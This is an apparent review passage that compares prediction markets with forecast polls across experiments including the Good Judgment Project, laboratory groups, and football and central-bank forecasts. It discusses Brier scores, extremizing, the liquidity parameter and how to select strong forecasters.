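Researchers have run markets and forecast pools on the same questions many times, and their accuracy scores are usually close. Large gaps tend to appear when one method had better forecasters or when the pool gave old and new forecasts equal weight.

### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison requires both methods to forecast the same thing at the same time. Many early claims that election markets beat opinion polls did not meet this requirement. An opinion poll records how people would vote today, while a market price estimates who will win in November, so treating a poll lead in March as a forecast overstates the leader's chances. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) cites work by Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien, who corrected the polls for this and got better forecasts than the Iowa Electronic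 Markets, a long-running real-money exchange.

The two crowds should also be similar. People who choose to bet on politics probably know more about it than people who answer a survey, and a prize for the best forecaster may draw more effort than a flat fee. To avoid such differences, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned its volunteers to markets or polls. Its researchers wrote in Scientific American that nobody had previously run an experiment on polls of large crowds of non-experts.

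The researcher should fix the pool's settings before the outcomes are known, because even the treatment of blank answers can decide the result. *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2005) used forecasts from a football contest whose website counted a missing forecast as 0.5. An earlier study that used the website's averages found one market significantly more accurate than the crowd. When Chen and colleagues left the blanks out, the difference was no longer significant. If 50 people say 0.80 and another 50 say nothing, counting the blanks as 0.5 gives an average of 0.65, while leaving them out gives 0.80.

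### An LMSR market against team polls

Atanasov and colleagues ran the most direct large test of an LMSR market in the fourth and last season of the project's tournament, using 136 questions on geopolitics, economics and public health. A little over 400 ordinary forecasters traded in an LMSR market with b = 250, and a similar number stated probabilities in teams. Separately, 122 elite forecasters traded in their own LMSR market, and another 139 elite forecasters formed ten polling teams. The elite forecasters had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. Each day the project compared the market prices with the pooled polls at the same hour. It had fitted the settings of its full algorithm, described in the previous section, to the three earlier seasons.

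| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of polls | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| LMSR market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Polls with the full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Across both crowds, the full algorithm beat the market by about 0.015, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Replacing ordinary forecasters with elite ones improved the score three times as much, by 0.045 (p < 0.001). A simple average of the elite polls beat the full algorithm applied to the ordinary ones. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of 0.672 would match the ordinary market's score, and one who always gave it 0.706 would match the elite market's. The logarithmic score ranked the market and the full algorithm in the same order for both crowds.

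A tie in this test doesn't rule out a real difference in accuracy. The polls led by 0.015 with a standard error of 0.010, so the data are compatible with a lead of about 0.035 for the polls or 0.005 for the market. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.015 would have required roughly 470 questions. A sponsor who tries both methods on 20 questions will learn almost nothing about which is more accurate.

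Elite crowds did better because of discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Their calibration was no better than the ordinary crowds'. Elite crowds also needed few people. When Atanasov and colleagues averaged random pairs of elite teams, totalling 24 to 28 people, the mean score rose only from 0.166 to 0.176. But these forecasters were unusually diligent, answering more than 70% of the questions on average and making over five forecasts on each.

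The design probably favoured the polls a little. Poll forecasters could share information with teammates while traders worked alone, so the test can't separate the value of pooling from the value of teamwork. Returning elite forecasters could also choose their system, and 85 of 107 chose the polls, where all of them had worked the season before. Atanasov and colleagues doubt that this changed the result, since the market would have needed a swing of about 25% in relative scores to gain a significant lead. The project assigned ordinary forecasters at random, which avoids self-selection, and in that comparison the full algorithm led by 0.012.

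### Extremizing the market's own prices

The full algorithm pushed the polls away from 0.50, but nobody had done the same to the market prices. Atanasov and colleagues tried it afterwards on the elite market:

| Extremizing parameter a | Source of the value | Elite market's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, raw prices | 0.173 |
| 1.32 | earlier seasons | 0.161 |
| 1.75 | best value in hindsight | 0.158 |

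The middle row is the fair comparison, because a sponsor could have known that value in advance. It closes about two-thirds of the gap to the elite polls' 0.156. The elite traders therefore knew nearly as much as the elite poll teams, but their prices were too close to 0.50.

The liquidity parameter b may be part of the cause. When cautious traders return repeatedly, the opening price still has some weight in the market price, and that weight grows with b. If the market opens at 0.50, this shrinks the traders' average log-odds toward zero, and extremizing scales them back up. An extremizing factor of 1.32 cancels the effect of an opening price with 24% of the weight, and a factor of 1.75 cancels the effect of one with 43%.

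A rough budget calculation supports the same conclusion. With b = 250 and shares that paid 100 in play money, one trader would have to spend her whole starting balance of 10,000 to move a single price from 0.50 to 0.665. Given a median question length of 82 days and a season of about nine months, perhaps 40 questions were open at a time. If all 122 elite traders had agreed about everything and spread their starting balances evenly, they could have moved each price from 0.50 to at most 0.85. Under the same assumptions, 400 ordinary traders could have reached 0.99. Real traders could exceed these limits by concentrating their money and reinvesting their winnings, but the same b restricted the small crowd much more than the large one.

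Atanasov and colleagues mention a smaller b as another remedy, but they could not test it because traders would have reacted to different prices. A smaller b would also have made prices noisier, and prices that behave like averages would probably not be extreme enough at any b. If a sponsor has past results, it seems safer to keep a b that gives steady prices and extremize the closing price by an amount fitted to earlier questions. A sponsor without past results has only the evidence from this one tournament.

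### Groups of three in the laboratory

Researchers have also compared market scoring rules with polls in the laboratory, using groups far smaller than the project's. In *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008) gave groups of three Caltech undergraduates private samples of coin flips and asked each group for a joint forecast. The simple version had two possible outcomes, while the complex version used three linked coins and had eight. The researchers measured how far each group's forecast was from the one a person with all the samples would have made.

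In the poll, each member stated a probability for every outcome, saw the group's average, and revised, five times in all. Everyone then received the same payment, based on the logarithmic score of the final average.

| Average distance from the fully informed forecast | Two outcomes | Eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Logarithmic market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |
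| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

With eight outcomes, the order book was significantly less accurate than the poll and the market scoring rule. Its traders concentrated on a few of the eight securities, and prices were wrong even for two outcomes whose probabilities everybody could work out without private information. The poll had a smaller average error than the market scoring rule in both versions of the experiment, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.098 and p = 0.324). Each method was used in only 32 rounds per version, with four groups, so the evidence that the poll is more accurate than the scoring rule is suggestive at best.

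Healy and colleagues attribute the poll's accuracy to two features. Its members shared one payoff, so nobody could gain by misleading the others, and averaging protected the group from its worst member. In the simple version of the poll, the last person's report was worse than average in 28 of 32 rounds, but the group's forecast was worse than average in only 8. Under the market scoring rule, the last report is the forecast, and it was worse than average in 18 rounds. However, the poll's sponsor pays for the same improvement three times, as it would if it scored each person separately.

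*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009), by John Ledyard, Robin Hanson and Takashi Ishikida, reports an experiment that separated collecting information from combining it. Subjects held different clues about several linked yes-or-no variables. Some groups traded with an automated market maker that took bets on any combination of the variables. Others used simple markets or a call market, which collects orders and fills them together. The experimenters also had people report individually under a scoring rule and combined those reports in two ways, producing the pools a sponsor would have had without a market. In related trials at Caltech, the company Net Exchange found that the combinatorial market maker and the call market both did better than markets that allowed bets only on single events. The Caltech trials support running one joint market on linked questions,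 but they don't settle whether such a market is more accurate than a pool.

### Order books against polls

The larger experiments before Season 4 used order books, so they bear on an LMSR market only indirectly. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports on more than 2,400 people whom the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned to an order book or to polls, over two seasons and 261 events. The order book beat the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons but lost to weighted and adjusted team polls, whose lead was largest at the start of long-running questions. Teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*.

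Those polls beat the order book, but Season 4's polls only tied with the LMSR market. Atanasov and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of market, because the LMSR had also beaten the order book in Season 3's randomised comparison.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) removed differences between crowds by using the same people for both methods. The project had randomly assigned 535 volunteers to an order-book market with 113 yes-or-no questions. Traders had to state their probability for an event before placing an order. The researchers then pooled these probabilities with an algorithm tuned on data from other forecasters in an earlier year.

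| Forecast from the same traders | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the newest 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized with a = 2 | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the full pool | 0.210 |

The full pool was more accurate than the market price, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The average of the two was significantly more accurate than the price alone (p = 0.004) and did better than it on 85% of the questions. This suggests that the price did not contain everything the traders believed, since their statements improved on it.

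The traders had seen the price and the standing offers before they stated a belief, so the pool could draw on both the market's information and their own. The study is therefore strong evidence that an order book leaves information out, but weaker evidence that a poll could replace one. Dana and colleagues found that beliefs attached to unfilled orders did not improve the pool, so a lack of trading partners did not explain the extra information. This weakens the argument that an LMSR market would leave out less because its traders never have to wait for a partner.

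The paper also stated that extremizing did not help its order-book prices. The journal has attached a correction to that statement, so the Season 4 prices are a better guide.

### Football games and central banks

Sports provide many more questions, and Chen and colleagues used 210 American football games from 2003. They compared two order-book markets, one with real money and one with play money, with a contest in which 1,966 registered forecasters were scored by a quadratic rule. They took each market's last price before noon on the day of the game, the contest's deadline. Converted to the scale used here, the Brier scores were 0.423 and 0.424 for the markets, 0.435 for the linear pool and 0.450 for the logarithmic pool. None of the differences was significant. Always forecasting 0.50 would have scored 0.500, so even the best method did only a little better than that.

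Two findings about pools differ from the results in geopolitical forecasting. Weighting forecasters by past score did not help, and neither did keeping only the best. The logarithmic pool also got worse as the number of forecasters rose beyond about 500, because low-ranked members often gave probabilities of 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues had moved those forecasts to 0.01 and 0.99, but they evidently still hurt the pool.

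Goel and colleagues compared betting markets with polls and simple formulas on a larger set of games. Each week they paid 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, three cents per forecast regardless of accuracy. They then averaged the answers of those who called themselves confident. They also used 1.4 million forecasts from a scored contest. Their simplest useful formula started from the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and added half the difference between the two teams' recent winning rates.

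| Method | Average error in forecasting who wins (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Las Vegas and TradeSports markets | 0.46 |
| Scored contest, Mechanical Turk poll, simple formula | 0.47 each |
| Home team always at 58% | 0.49 |

For the final margin of points, the Las Vegas market was 1% more accurate than the contest and 3% more accurate than the formula. Goel and colleagues conclude that a sponsor should weigh the cost of a market against a benefit that may be modest. Dana and colleagues suggest that results from football may not generalise far, because fans see betting odds and statistics everywhere, so a poll of fans may partly repeat the market's forecast. People forecasting one company's project have no published odds to draw on.

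The most recent of these comparisons is between Polymarket, a large order-book exchange, and Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of elite forecasters. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares their forecasts of interest-rate decisions by four central banks, with three possible outcomes for each meeting. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, it reports an average Brier score of 0.135 for the company's forecasters against 0.159 for Polymarket, and a better score for the forecasters on 76% of days. The result agrees with the elite crowds' lead in Season 4. However, Good Judgment has an interest in the result, and forecasts for the same meeting on successive days are nearly identical, so the 1,756 daily forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. Its forecasters could also see Polymarket's prices, which are public.

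### What a plain average lacks

A simple average gives a forecast from three months ago the same weight as one from this morning. In a market, someone with this morning's news moves the price, and an old opinion counts only if its owner still backs it with money. In the table from Dana and colleagues, dropping the oldest 80% of beliefs also favored recent information, and it cut the pool's error score by 0.034. A market also gives more influence to people who bet more, and successful traders have more to bet. Weighting the pool by past accuracy similarly gave more influence to forecasters with better records. It cut the score by another 0.032, which made the pool more accurate than the market price. Extremizing cut the score by only 0.007 more, but it was added last and might have contributed more in a different order.

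The same reasoning explains the difference between the two crowds in Season 4. The full algorithm improved on a simple average by 0.025 for ordinary forecasters but by 0.010 for elite ones. When everybody is skilled and revises often, there are fewer stale or poor forecasts for the algorithm to discount. The simple average scored slightly better than the raw LMSR price for elite forecasters but worse for ordinary ones.

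The football results are also consistent with this. Chen and colleagues used forecasts made a few days or hours before each game, so few were out of date, and the simple average did about as well as any other pool.

It is less clear whether hard problems favour markets. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019), who review work in favour of simple averaging, cite an argument by Thomas Malone and colleagues that averaging suits estimating a single number, while complicated situations need more elaborate mechanisms such as prediction markets. In the experiments by Healy and colleagues, the order book did well with two outcomes but failed with eight, where the repeated poll did best. The groups had only three people, too few to keep eight order-book prices accurate. A large crowd might do better, and an LMSR market lost less of its accuracy than the order book as the problem grew.

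### Finding the better forecasters

The choice of people mattered more than the choice of method, so a sponsor will want to know who its best forecasters are. Atanasov and colleagues measured the correlation between a person's rank in one season and her rank in the next, among ordinary forecasters who stayed in the same kind of system. It was 0.20 for market earnings and 0.38 for poll scores. On average, someone at the 90th percentile in one season would be at about the 58th percentile the next season in the market, or the 65th in the polls.

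Earnings depend more on luck than Brier scores do, because one large bet can determine a trader's earnings for the year, while the Brier score on any question stays between 0 and 2. Design changes may also have lowered the market's figure, since some traders had to learn a new system between seasons. The project used order books in Season 2, both order books and LMSR markets in Season 3, and only LMSR markets in Season 4.

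In Season 3, all the elite forecasters worked in polls, and those who had qualified as market traders scored about the same as those who had qualified in polls. Only 21 people had just qualified through a market, so the test would have missed a small difference. Still, the result suggests that the top-earning traders are usually good forecasters and not merely clever traders.

A sponsor who runs a market can reduce the role of luck in ranking traders by asking for their probabilities and ranking them on the accuracy of those. In the order-book study by Dana and colleagues, the accuracy of traders' stated beliefs had a correlation of 0.55 with their trading profits, so the two measures overlap but differ enough to make collecting the beliefs worthwhile.

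### Cost, speed and secrecy

The project paid traders and poll forecasters the same gift certificates, and its play-money subsidy cost nothing, so Season 4 gives no direct comparison of cost. As a rough estimate, if shares paid $1 in real money and b = 250, the market maker could lose at most $173 on a yes-or-no market opening at 0.50. For 136 such questions, the limit would be about $23,600, or $193 for each of 122 traders. The project's certificates were worth a similar amount, at $250 plus $100 for returning forecasters. Unlike the certificates, which rewarded only participation, the subsidy rewards traders who move the price towards the outcome.

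Hanson designed market scoring rules to avoid the work of choosing and fitting a pooling formula. The Season 4 scores suggest that an LMSR market avoids that work with little loss of accuracy, at least if the sponsor extremizes the prices. Elite crowds are hard to assemble for either method. Finding them took the project several seasons and thousands of volunteers.

Whether pooled beliefs or market prices are more accurate may depend on how far away the answer is. In the study by Dana and colleagues, where lower scores are better, pooled beliefs scored 0.232 and the order-book price 0.271 in the first half of the time a question was open. In the second half, the price was slightly better, at 0.185 against 0.191. An agency that has to order vaccine months ahead would therefore have more reason to collect stated probabilities than one that needs an update on the final day. Prices also did worse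 relative to beliefs when the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was wide.

A sponsor does not have to collect traders' beliefs for the whole length of a question. Dana and colleagues simulated a forecast that averaged beliefs with prices for the first 30 days of each question and used prices alone after that. It scored 0.218, achieving about half the improvement that came from having beliefs every day. The sponsor of an LMSR market could ask traders for their beliefs on the trading form during the first month, although none of these studies combined beliefs with LMSR prices.

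A company that needs to keep its forecasts secret may reject a market even if the market would be more accurate. A market has to show its price to everyone who trades, so each trader learns what the company expects. Atanasov and colleagues quote Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who said the company stopped one of its prediction market projects because the forecasts it most wanted were so sensitive that "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider." A poll can collect each person's probability without revealing the combined forecast, and with a small elite crowd, fewer people could leak the question itself.
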